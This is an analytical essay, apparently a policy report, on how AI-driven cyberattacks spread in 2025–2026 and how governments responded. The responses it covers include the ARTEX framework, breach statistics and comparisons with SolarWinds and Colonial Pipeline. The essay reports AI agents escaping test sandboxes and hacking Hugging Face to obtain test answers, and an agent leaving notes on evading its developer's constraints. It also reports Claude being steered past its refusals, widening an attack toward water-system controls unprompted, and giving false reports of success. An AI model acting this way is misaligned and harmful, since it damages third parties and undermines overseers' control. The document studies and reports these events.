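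The group also targeted roughly fifty organisations. Its members mostly built the tools and read the results, and some of the agents kept working while the members were away. Anthropic wrote that the members did hands-on work only against victims in China, but it also reported that the group had obtained citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. If both statements are right, agents took those records without any hands-on work by the members. In the espionage campaign, by contrast, a person seems to have approved any data taken from a victim's network.

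In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude in a political hacking campaign against European parties, media and think tanks. The activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform, and ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that humans in these cases often supervised the attacks instead of carrying them out directly. Anthropic did not update its November 2025 estimate of four to six human decisions per attack, so outsiders cannot measure how much the human role had shrunk. All these attackers used ordinary Claude models, and did so after Anthropic had improved its detection in response to the espionage campaign.

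### A framework anyone could download

The espionage group had to build its own orchestration framework, but less than a year later attackers could download one. The best known is ARTEX, a tool meant for authorised security testing that a Chinese security engineer put on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. The user describes a goal in words, and its AI agents turn it into commands.

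The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks, on 13 November 2026, exactly a year after the espionage disclosure. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* that both criminals and state-backed hackers were using it. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. According to Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the alert, malicious use had begun by August. The alert mentions the theft of about 67,000 people's details from South Korean financial institutions, and attempts to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems after a breach at the software company ConnectWise.

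ARTEX works with almost any model, and attackers mostly paired it with cheap Chinese ones, especially from DeepSeek. Even if Anthropic banned every hacker it found, attackers using those models would be unaffected. The developer denied responsibility for the crimes and removed the program in October, but other people kept copying and adapting it.

Researchers have tried to estimate how many people run ARTEX by counting the control panels that users leave visible on the internet. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports 8,427 panels between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer had taken the program down, so the removal came too late to stop it spreading. But not all the panels belong to attackers, because security researchers and professional testers also use ARTEX, and many of them probably tried it once it was in the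 news.

### What governments saw that autumn

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave the clearest official account of a general rise, writing on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's explanation that free hacking frameworks, cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to other models had become widely available. The centre did not publish a number of incidents, so readers cannot tell how large the rise was.

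British officials had sounded less certain three weeks earlier, when the centre launched its annual review on 3 November. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Software makers were finding far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them, according to Martin's *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

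The two statements are compatible if the earlier one was about newly found flaws and the later one was about attacks on old weaknesses. The centre may also have written its review before it learned of the autumn's incidents. Either way, a specialist agency did not report until late November that the rise had begun in September, so official confirmation can come about two months after a change begins.

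The FBI went further on 5 December. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI, described ARTEX as one example of a "broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. It said campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world had been under way since at least October. The warning draws on reports to the FBI and the bureau's own investigations rather than on a developer's view of its own customers. But the FBI named no victims and gave no count. ThreatRoundup adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies.

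One victim, the European Commission, confirmed on 19 November that it had detected an "AI-generated cybercampaign" on 22 October, according to Cameron's *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) says this was the first time the EU had reported an attack that used an AI tool. The Commission would not name the tool, but Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) cites a Politico report that the EU's own security team had identified it as ARTEX.

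The incident reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and other personnel systems for more than ten days. The Commission had taken several services offline as a precaution, which caused some of the disruption. It found no evidence of a breach affecting its staff broadly. The damage was modest, but the confirmation is valuable because no victim of the 2025 espionage campaign has publicly said the same.

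### More attacks or more reports?

Japan published figures that show how hard it is to measure the rise. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within days of discovering them. The regulator's table of leaks caused by unauthorised access, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), gives these totals:

| Month in 2026 | Reports | Reports a day | Number of people affected still unknown |
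|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 3% |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 7% |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 8% |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 5% |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 6% |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 19% |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 24% |

The daily rate rose about fivefold between September and October. *Double Trouble* (2026), by Nippon.com's staff, notes that the regulator had received 2,094 reports since April, far more than the 1,256 it received in the whole previous fiscal year. *Double Trouble* says AI had probably helped in many of the breaches, but the regulator's table does not mention AI.

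One attack can also produce several reports. When someone breaks into a contractor that holds a company's customer data, both the contractor and the company may report the incident. At September's pace, the regulator would have received about 162 reports in the first 16 days of October. It received 668 more than that, and a breach of a single contractor with 668 clients could in principle account for all the extra reports.

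*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that a 13 November attack on KARTE, a service run by the Japanese company Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company had filed a report, that one attack would have produced more reports than the regulator had received from April to mid-October. The article also cites a private survey that found 52 breaches at providers of cloud services to businesses in November, up from fewer than ten a month until the summer. Attackers do seem to have hit more shared suppliers, but counting reports overstates the number of separate attacks.

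Companies may also have become quicker to report. The rules cover suspected leaks as well as confirmed ones, and the share of reports filed before the number of people affected was known rose from 3 percent in April to 24 percent in October. That rise could come from nervous companies reporting before they investigate, or from clients waiting for a breached supplier to tell them what it lost.

Some of the growth is harder to dismiss. Reports had nearly doubled between April and September, before ARTEX became a national scandal. In October, 22 reports involved more than a million people each, compared with five in all of September. Double counting could inflate that figure too, but a leak of that size is hard to overlook even in a quiet month, so greater vigilance is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

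Investigators have tied only a small part of this directly to AI. EconoTimes' *GMO Says ARTEX Was Used in Attacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) reports that the security company GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae found ARTEX on a system used against Japanese companies and linked about 20 targets to it. Eight companies had disclosed leaks, which eSecurity Planet's *ARTEX AI Tool Linked to Cyberattacks on Japanese Companies* (2026) also reports. GMO found six more systems that used AI, so the true number of targets was probably higher, but still far below 830.

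An investigation led by JPCERT/CC, Japan's centre for coordinating responses to cyberattacks, found about 1,000 servers that hackers had probably used for AI-run attacks since October. Most hosted tools such as ARTEX, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026). Yet Ken Sajo, an analyst at the centre, thought the use of AI in attacks was still at an early stage. A server may also have scanned thousands of websites without getting into any.

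Investigators had also become better at recognising AI. They could not have detected Claude's part in the 2025 campaigns from victims' logs, but ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in such logs, and the FBI published that clue along with others. Some of the apparent rise therefore comes from defenders recognising attacks they would once have attributed to a person or a script. But attackers can remove the name, and defenders will miss many attacks that use lesser-known tools.

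Publicity can also lead people to see AI attacks where there were none. The FBI's November alert coincided with failures at Microsoft 365, several American banks and the country's air traffic authority. Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the outages to the tool. Counting them as AI attacks would overstate how common such attacks were.

### What counts as common

The interval depends on which of these events a person takes as the sign that such attacks had become common.

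| Sign | Date | Days after 13 November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic disrupts the earliest operations in its September report | December 2025 | 18–48 |
| A lone activist runs a campaign with AI agents | Spring 2026 | 108–199 |
| Anthropic reports the method in every class of attacker it investigated | 10 September 2026 | 301 |
| The rise observed by Britain's cyber security centre begins | September 2026 | 292–321 |
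| Breach reports jump in Japan | 1–16 October 2026 | 322–337 |
| Most attacks work this way | No evidence that this has happened | – |

Such attacks took at most 291 days to spread across classes of attacker. The 301-day figure runs to the day Anthropic announced the spread, but the last cases date from August. The true interval could be much shorter, because the activist was at work by spring and Anthropic did not give start dates for most of the other operations. An operation that the company stopped in December may even have begun before 13 November, in which case its victims had no warning.

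If "common" means that an ordinary company should expect such an attack, the attacks may have taken longer than 301 days to become common. Anthropic's report cannot establish that ordinary companies should expect one, because it covers unusual cases that Anthropic selected from its own customers. The British and Japanese evidence is better suited to the question and suggests September or October, ten to eleven months after the disclosure. If "common" means that most attackers work this way, such attacks had not demonstrably become common even by December 2026.

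The best single estimate is that the November disclosure gave defenders ten months' notice. Counting from the disclosure of the extortion campaign would add about two and a half months, but November is the fairer starting point. The earlier disclosure described a criminal working closely with Claude, and few people could have prepared for self-running attacks based on that. Ten months is enough time for a hospital to replace an old VPN, but tight for a government that must first find the money.

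### Old weaknesses and new speed

The value of ten months' warning depends on whether defenders already knew what to do. The National Cyber Security Centre thinks they did, and titled its November post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin quotes its view that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The centre also found the new attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, until someone builds a stealthier framework.

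Much of the other evidence supports the centre. The ShinyHunters affiliates mostly got in with stolen or carelessly exposed logins. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside, a mistake companies can already prevent with existing methods. The FBI says ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. It first advises listing these systems and taking them off the internet where possible.

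The centre's claim has three weaknesses, though. It covers only what British officials had seen. The Changsha group was looking for flaws that nobody else knew about, which would have no fix available. The activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites.

A company's safety also often depends on someone else's security practices. The KARTE attack affected 2,200 companies, and perfect passwords at all of them might not have prevented it, because the attackers went after their supplier. The companies could only have chosen a safer supplier or given it less data.

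Finally, preventable attacks still succeed when there are enough of them. Suppose an organisation stops 99 percent of serious attempts. With ten attempts a year, it can expect one break-in a decade. With 200 a year and the same defences, it can expect two every year. Speed also helps attacks succeed. A three-hour intrusion may be over before a person has read the alert, so the FBI now advises organisations to let their systems cut off stolen logins and isolate infected machines automatically, which goes beyond what most people mean by basic security.

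The centre does not expect attackers to rely only on familiar methods for long. In its annual review's chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judged that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to make attackers faster and more efficient. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), about the progress of the most advanced models. This is consistent with the November post, which described what attackers were doing with cheap tools, because criminals can be using familiar methods while the most advanced models learn new ones.

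At least for the attacks of autumn 2026, most of the remedies were available on the day Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign. According to Verizon figures that Michael Coates gave Congress, organisations typically took less than a ninth of the 301 days that followed to fix flaws at the edge of their networks. But they had left nearly half of those flaws at least partly unfixed, and new ones kept appearing.

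## What was the warning about, and why was it read so differently?

The two campaigns showed that people could use a commercial AI agent to do most of the work of breaking into networks. No particular policy follows from that finding, and most commentators drew the same lesson they had been drawing before. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studies how disasters change policy, offers an explanation in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019). He argues that a large event soon becomes a symbol, and people in a policy debate can give it whatever meaning suits their goals.

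Nearly all the argument was about the espionage campaign. The extortion campaign led Public Citizen to call for regulation, but it didn't start a comparable dispute.

### Regulation or regulatory capture

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, raised the alarm about unregulated AI on the day of the November disclosure, Common Dreams reported. He had wanted regulation for months, and the hacking gave him a new argument for it. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, describes a June essay in which Murphy accused AI companies of a "fraud" on Americans that could end in mass job losses.

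Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Murphy on X: "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." Regulatory capture means that a company gets rules written to suit itself. LeCun accused these people of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, in the post quoted by IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*.

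David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had made the same charge before the disclosure, as *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported on 14 October 2025. Like Murphy, he took the campaign as confirmation of what he already thought. He was still making the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

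LeCun's worry has some basis. Anthropic caught the spies because they used a model on its own servers, so anyone who concludes that developers must watch their customers will object to open models, whose developers can't. But the disclosure rules that Anthropic supported before Congress were light and covered only the largest developers, although it also asked for rapid government testing of new models. In June 2026 the government restricted Anthropic's own best models, which a company hoping to capture its regulator is unlikely to want. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest a commercial motive that doesn't involve regulators. Developers need enormous investment, and announcing that a model is dangerous is one way to look like the leader.

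A company can give an accurate warning for selfish reasons. The attacks of autumn 2026 fit Anthropic's forecast, and many of the attackers used cheap open models, so it has become harder to avoid deciding what to do about those models.

Murphy's reading is also incomplete. Anthropic already screened its customers and employed investigators, so a law requiring every developer to do the same would have changed little in this case. It would matter more for less careful developers, but it wouldn't affect attackers who run a model on their own computers.

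### A Chinese threat

In Congress, many members treated the campaign as one more Chinese attack, and Logan Graham of Anthropic used it to argue for restrictions on selling chips to China. Some outside analysts thought the method suited China. Just Security described the country's state-linked hacking groups as businesses that break into many organisations and sell what they find, for which automation was a natural next step.

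Uren (2025) also argued, in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, that an agent that sometimes makes mistakes is still useful to spies who want to hack widely, because they can move on to another victim. It is much less useful to an agency with one well-guarded target, which Uren saw as the usual situation for Western intelligence. Uren therefore expected China and North Korea to adopt the method first.

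The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* took the campaign as a sign that democracies were "dangerously unprepared". It also said the hackers had carried out thousands of actions per second, a figure Anthropic had corrected the previous week.

The danger is less specific to China than these headlines suggest. Just Security pointed out that Russian criminals or Iranian hackers could do much the same with the same tools. Anthropic had not linked the extortionist to China, and by September 2026 the company was describing suspected Russian spies and a French-speaking activist. Chip restrictions might keep China from training an equally good model, but they could not have stopped a group using an American one.

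### An ordinary security problem, or a message

Many security specialists thought defenders already had the remedies. Woodward and Rogoyski, for example, write that AI lets attackers exploit existing gaps on a larger scale but does not yet get them into networks where basic security is sound. On this reading, updates and better passwords are needed more than AI policy, though a government could pursue both.

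The group tried to hide, which is hard to reconcile with Tiffany Saade's theory in CyberScoop that Beijing wanted publicity for what its hackers could do.

Uren's explanation is more convincing. Uren thought the campaign looked like a research project on using AI for espionage. That would explain why the group put its effort into the orchestration framework and used common hacking tools. It would also make the small number of break-ins less reassuring, because the group would have been after the method as much as the data. Anthropic could close the group's accounts, but the group would keep what it had learned. Nobody outside the group can check either theory.

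### The dispute over the label

The day after the disclosure, a user of the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, posted *Anthropic says it's highly confident a Chinese state*. The user had expected a lot of discussion, found little, and wondered whether they were overreacting. Yudkowsky had predicted roughly this in his essay on fire alarms, where he argued that people judge a danger partly by whether others seem worried.

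One commenter replied that people were busy and had discussed the case elsewhere. Another distrusted Anthropic because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wrongly predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by September 2025. This commenter wanted independent confirmation but said they would be very surprised if Anthropic had made up the whole story.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from August 2026, calls the espionage campaign the first of several warning shots that policymakers ignored. It says Washington's biggest response was a "sleepy congressional hearing" that also covered quantum and cloud computing. It acknowledges two excuses for the lack of urgency: people were still steering Claude, and the public could not see the effects.

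*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* sets stricter conditions. Besides happening early enough, an event must be sudden, surprising and visibly the work of AI. It must also make a strong impression and turn people against further AI development, and somebody must have a policy ready.

As a warning, the espionage campaign was well timed, and AI's role was visible because the model's developer, Anthropic, reported what the model had done. The campaign did badly on most other criteria. The public saw no damage, and specialists had expected something like it for years. It also didn't produce much hostility to AI development, because Anthropic could argue that defenders needed the same abilities.

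That last test depends on which danger people have in mind. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* supports a halt to more advanced AI, so it counts a rush to buy AI-based defences as a failure, while a hospital's security chief might count it as a success. People therefore disagree over whether the campaign was a warning shot partly because they wanted it to lead to different things.

The essayist Gwern objects to the term "warning shot". Gwern argues that people who dismiss a danger as theoretical say they will take it seriously after a warning shot, but then aren't convinced by an event that does no harm. Once an event does serious harm, it is no longer a warning. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* also objects on moral grounds, calling it awful to hope for a disaster because it would win people over. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that even an unambiguous shock might get a minimal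 response or one that backfires.

### Why a warning might not slow a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses game theory to argue that a warning shot by itself would not slow a race to build human-level AI. In a simplified version of the argument, two developers are racing, and the leader has probability *p* of building the system safely. Success is worth *V* to the leader and nothing to the follower. A disaster means a loss of *D* for each developer.

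- The leader can expect *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D*.
- The follower can expect −(1 − *p*)*D*.
- The advantage of leading is the difference, *pV*.

The cost of a disaster, *D*, doesn't affect the difference between leading and following. If *V* is 100 and *p* is 0.8, leading is worth 80 more than following whether a disaster costs 50 or 500. At 500, the leader can expect to lose 20 and the follower 100. So a warning shot that convinces both developers that a disaster would be worse than they thought gives neither a reason to let the other go first.

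It can even speed them up. Suppose each developer thinks it has a 0.8 probability of succeeding safely and its rival has only 0.6. The advantage of leading is 80 + 0.2*D*, which rises from 90 to 180 as *D* goes from 50 to 500. Each developer becomes more eager to win because it has more to fear from what its rival would build.

The result assumes that somebody will build the system. An enforceable agreement that stopped both racers would change the choice, as would making developers pay for the harm they cause, the kind of remedy *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* favours. The model is about a catastrophe that hits the racers themselves, whereas the victims of the 2025 campaigns were mostly other organisations. But the reasoning resembles what people said after the disclosures. Anthropic said that defenders needed models like Claude, and Trump postponed his order on AI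 testing because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

### What misuse can show about misalignment

The campaigns are good evidence about what AI systems can do. Claude used hacking skills on real networks, though unreliably, and an AI system that escaped its developers' control would need the same skills. After November, people had less reason to dismiss the danger of uncontrolled AI on the grounds that models lacked those skills.

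The campaigns are also evidence about how well developers control their models. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the operators got it to comply. The company then took up to two weeks to notice the spies. A developer that takes that long to spot people misusing its model may also be slow to spot a model misbehaving on its own.

The campaigns provide almost no evidence about what a model would do without malicious users, because the operators supplied the goal and chose the targets. Someone who thought there was a one in five chance that advanced models will tend to pursue goals nobody gave them should still think roughly that after the espionage campaign, since a model would be about as likely to do what a spy asks either way. For the same reason, the campaign is not evidence that models are safe when honest people use them.

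Claude's false reports of success are harder to classify. The operators did not want invented passwords, so in a loose sense Claude failed to do what they intended. But models make things up in harmless work too, and nothing Anthropic published suggests Claude was trying to hinder the attack.

A later case makes the distinction even less clear. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. It also cites the security company Dragos, which found that Claude played the main technical part in a breach at a large Mexican water utility. The attackers had not set out to reach the equipment that runs the water system, but Claude identified the systems connected to it, rated them as especially valuable and worked out a possible way in.

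The attack was still misuse, because people had sent Claude into the network. But Claude expanded it in a way they had not asked for, and people who worry only about the attackers' intentions would have missed the most dangerous part.

### The agents that got out in 2026

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, in what the company believed was an isolated environment. They found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face without being told to, apparently to find the answers to the test.

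Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, dated between 9 and 13 July. Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit* quotes the company's estimate that the agent spent about two and a half days inside its systems. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* cites a Reuters report that an agent at OpenAI had also left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape the company's internal constraints. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the break-in.

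Anthropic then searched its records and found three less serious incidents in which its models had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations. Meta disclosed a case on 6 August.

These incidents are much more direct evidence about misalignment. To continue the example above, suppose an unprompted break-in is four times as likely if models tend to pursue goals nobody gave them than if they don't. A person who had put the chance that models have this tendency at one in five should now put it at one in two. The factor of four is only illustrative, and it should be smaller if the reduced safeguards made the models unusually willing to hack.

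Woodward and Rogoyski reject the idea that these models went rogue. In their view, OpenAI told the models to find complex paths through a computer system and failed to enforce any boundaries. They would blame the people who reduced the safeguards and did not isolate the test properly.

They are right about who was responsible, but the incident also fits the definition of misalignment used here. OpenAI wanted the models to solve the exercises and had tried to contain them. Instead, the models broke into Hugging Face to try to get a good score. A stronger barrier would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the models were trying to do.

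Even after this case, people disagreed about the danger. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) took it mainly as a warning that more capable AI would put hospitals, utilities and banks at greater risk, which is close to how people had read the 2025 campaigns. In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the hacks seriously but said people were using them as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, pointed out that the most capable models need machines found only in data centres, and saw no chance that one could copy itself out and run elsewhere.

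By then, Amodei had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would spread, survive or escape the police. Critics had made the same complaint about the 2025 disclosures, that a company was asking people to be alarmed without giving them enough evidence to check its claims.

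### How much stronger was the reaction?

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face break-in. On 3 August, the leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing. They took 13 days, as long as the House Committee on Homeland Security had taken to invite Amodei to testify after the November disclosure.

The second reaction was broader and more hostile. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on the same day, called the event "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that it preserve its records. Congress had treated Anthropic as a helpful witness in November, but these officials treated OpenAI as a possible culprit. Later, in a newsletter under the line "After the warning shots come the pleas", Anthropic co-founder Clark wrote that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to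 help them pace AI progress.

The European Commission was planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that Reuters relayed on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped from tests and hacked others. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought the EU's AI Act did not cover such testing because of an exemption for research.

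The Commission has no equivalent investigation of the espionage campaign. But it gained its powers to enforce the act against developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so it could not have used them in November 2025, however worried it was. The reactions differed partly because of what officials were able to do at the time.

### Testing the explanations

| Event | Named victims | Who reported it first | Harm the public could see | Official reaction |
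|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No | The AI's developer | None | A hearing in Congress |
| Mexican breaches, 2025–26 | Yes | Security companies | Large data thefts | Little in Washington |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | The victim | Very little | Demands from Congress and 15 states, planned EU investigation |

The amount of visible harm doesn't explain the responses to all three cases. Little visible harm could explain the weak response in November, but the Mexican breaches did far more damage than the break-in at Hugging Face and got much less attention from American policymakers. The breaches may have had more effect in Mexico, which *What Makes a Warning Shot?* does not cover.

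The espionage campaign was hard to picture and impossible to confirm because its victims were unnamed. A named victim can describe what happened, as Hugging Face did before anyone knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. But the Mexican agencies were also named, so naming victims isn't enough.

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the source of a warning probably matters most, since AI companies themselves stressed the importance of the 2026 escapes. This explains why the Mexican case, which came from lesser-known security companies, attracted so little interest. It doesn't explain the November case, which Anthropic disclosed in a dedicated report that got front-page coverage. An AI company can get people's attention more easily than a small security firm, but readers have more reason to suspect its motives. They had less reason to suspect OpenAI in July, because it was admitting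 a failure that the victim had already reported.

**Gradual escalation** could make people either less or more likely to respond to later attacks. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* warns of "frog boiling", in which people get used to each slightly worse attack and never become alarmed. By contrast, *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a work of disaster research, cites evidence that new policy usually follows accumulated experience rather than a single event. The November disclosure may therefore have made officials more ready to act on Claude Mythos Preview or Hugging Face, even though nobody cited it. Because escalation could explain either silence or alarm, its effect is hard to test with a handful of cases.

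The best explanation for the difference may be that officials could reach the party at fault. A state attorney general can demand records from OpenAI but can do very little to spies in China. The escapes also surprised people more, since spies had always used new tools, while few people expected a safety test to lead to an attack on another company. The models had also improved. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* found that Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, were far better at exploiting software than the earlier trend suggested.

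*We have been warned* argues that if OpenAI can patch over the problem for a while, people will find the July incident less memorable, which could weaken it as a warning. It adds that the underlying problem may return with a stronger model.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that draws government attention to a problem. As DeLeo and colleagues explain, Kingdon thought policy changes when three "streams" come together: a problem that people notice, a solution that someone has prepared, and a political mood that favours action. Together they open a "policy window", usually for a short time.

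In November 2025 only the first was clearly present. The House hearing had no bill before it, and the administration was still dismantling the previous government's AI safety measures. By June 2026 Mythos had changed the political mood, and officials could draw on existing plans for testing models. The November disclosure might have had more effect if it had come after Mythos.

Birkland narrowed Kingdon's idea so that researchers could measure it. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, and it either causes harm or suggests future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time.

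The espionage campaign was rare and suggested future harm, but it doesn't fit the rest of the definition well. The victims were about thirty unidentified organisations in several countries, which had little in common and did not speak up as a group. Anthropic told some of them, and the authorities, weeks before it told the public. The campaign also left nothing to photograph, whereas Birkland thinks the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill was so influential partly because television showed oil covering the Alaskan wilderness. The spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

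A law passed after a disaster does not prove that anyone has learned from it. DeLeo and colleagues note that many such laws only send more money to existing programmes. Attention can also lead to no change, as often happens after American school shootings, when each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. The dispute between Murphy and LeCun was a small example of this.

Birkland has looked for the effects of events over the following two years. By that measure, it is too early to conclude that the November disclosure had no effect, because its two years run until November 2027. But as time passes, its effects become harder to separate from those of later events.

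### How governments reacted to earlier shocks

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. It spread by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common software, and slowed thousands of machines until they were useless. Administrators struggled to share fixes because many had disconnected from the network. About five weeks later, the Pentagon's research agency announced the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to coordinate experts in future incidents, whereas the espionage disclosure led to a hearing in about the same time.

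SolarWinds is a closer comparison because it too was espionage. Russian spies had hidden a back door in an update to the company's network software, which thousands of customers installed. The news broke on 13 December 2020, and the cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect the affected products the same day. President Biden signed a broad executive order on cybersecurity 150 days later.

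The public saw no more damage from SolarWinds than from the espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed. FireEye, the security company that raised the alarm about SolarWinds after finding the spies in its own network, also had a commercial interest, because it sold protection against such attacks. But the spies had broken into federal agencies too, so the US government could find the evidence on its own machines without having to trust FireEye. The victims' silence is therefore a better explanation for the weak reaction to Anthropic's warning than the lack of visible damage or Anthropic's commercial interest.

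Biden's order also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, the model for the AI review board later proposed on Lawfare. The Trump administration dismissed the cyber board's members in January 2025, ten months before Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign.

The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline became public on 7 May 2021. The attackers hit the company's billing systems and never reached the pipeline's controls, but Colonial stopped pumping, and drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol. Within three weeks, American regulators required the operators of major pipelines to report cyberattacks. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* contrasts the Colonial attack with those on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016, which were more sophisticated but left little impression outside the security community.

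| Event | Government response | Time from public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | First emergency response team | About 5 weeks |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Order to disconnect affected software | Same day |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Executive order on cybersecurity | 150 days |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Reporting rules for pipelines | About 3 weeks |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hearing in Congress | 34 days |
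| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Executive order on testing AI models | 56 days |

Officials had been drafting Biden's order since SolarWinds, so the Colonial attack, which came five days before he signed it, can at most have sped it up. There is similar reason for caution in crediting the espionage disclosure for Trump's order of June 2026, which came 201 days later and had a much closer link to Mythos.

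People remember these older shocks partly because governments responded to them, while many other intrusions led to no response. Comparing the espionage campaign only with these shocks therefore makes the reaction to it look unfairly weak. A fair test would count how many serious intrusions since 1988 changed policy and how many did not.

The governments also had different powers. The Pentagon was already funding much of the early internet, CISA could give orders to federal agencies, and regulators had authority over pipelines. No American agency had similar power over AI developers in November 2025, and giving one that power would have required a new law. Such laws are slow to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* points out that California took from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, until September 2025 to pass SB 53, which mostly requires developers to be more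 open about safety.

The speed of a response is also a poor predictor of whether it works. The first emergency response team helped administrators coordinate, but worms caused widespread disruption again in the early 2000s. Under the pipeline rules, the government learns of attacks sooner, but the rules don't necessarily prevent them. So even if Congress had acted within five weeks of Anthropic's disclosure, we could not tell from these cases whether there would have been fewer victims in the autumn of 2026.
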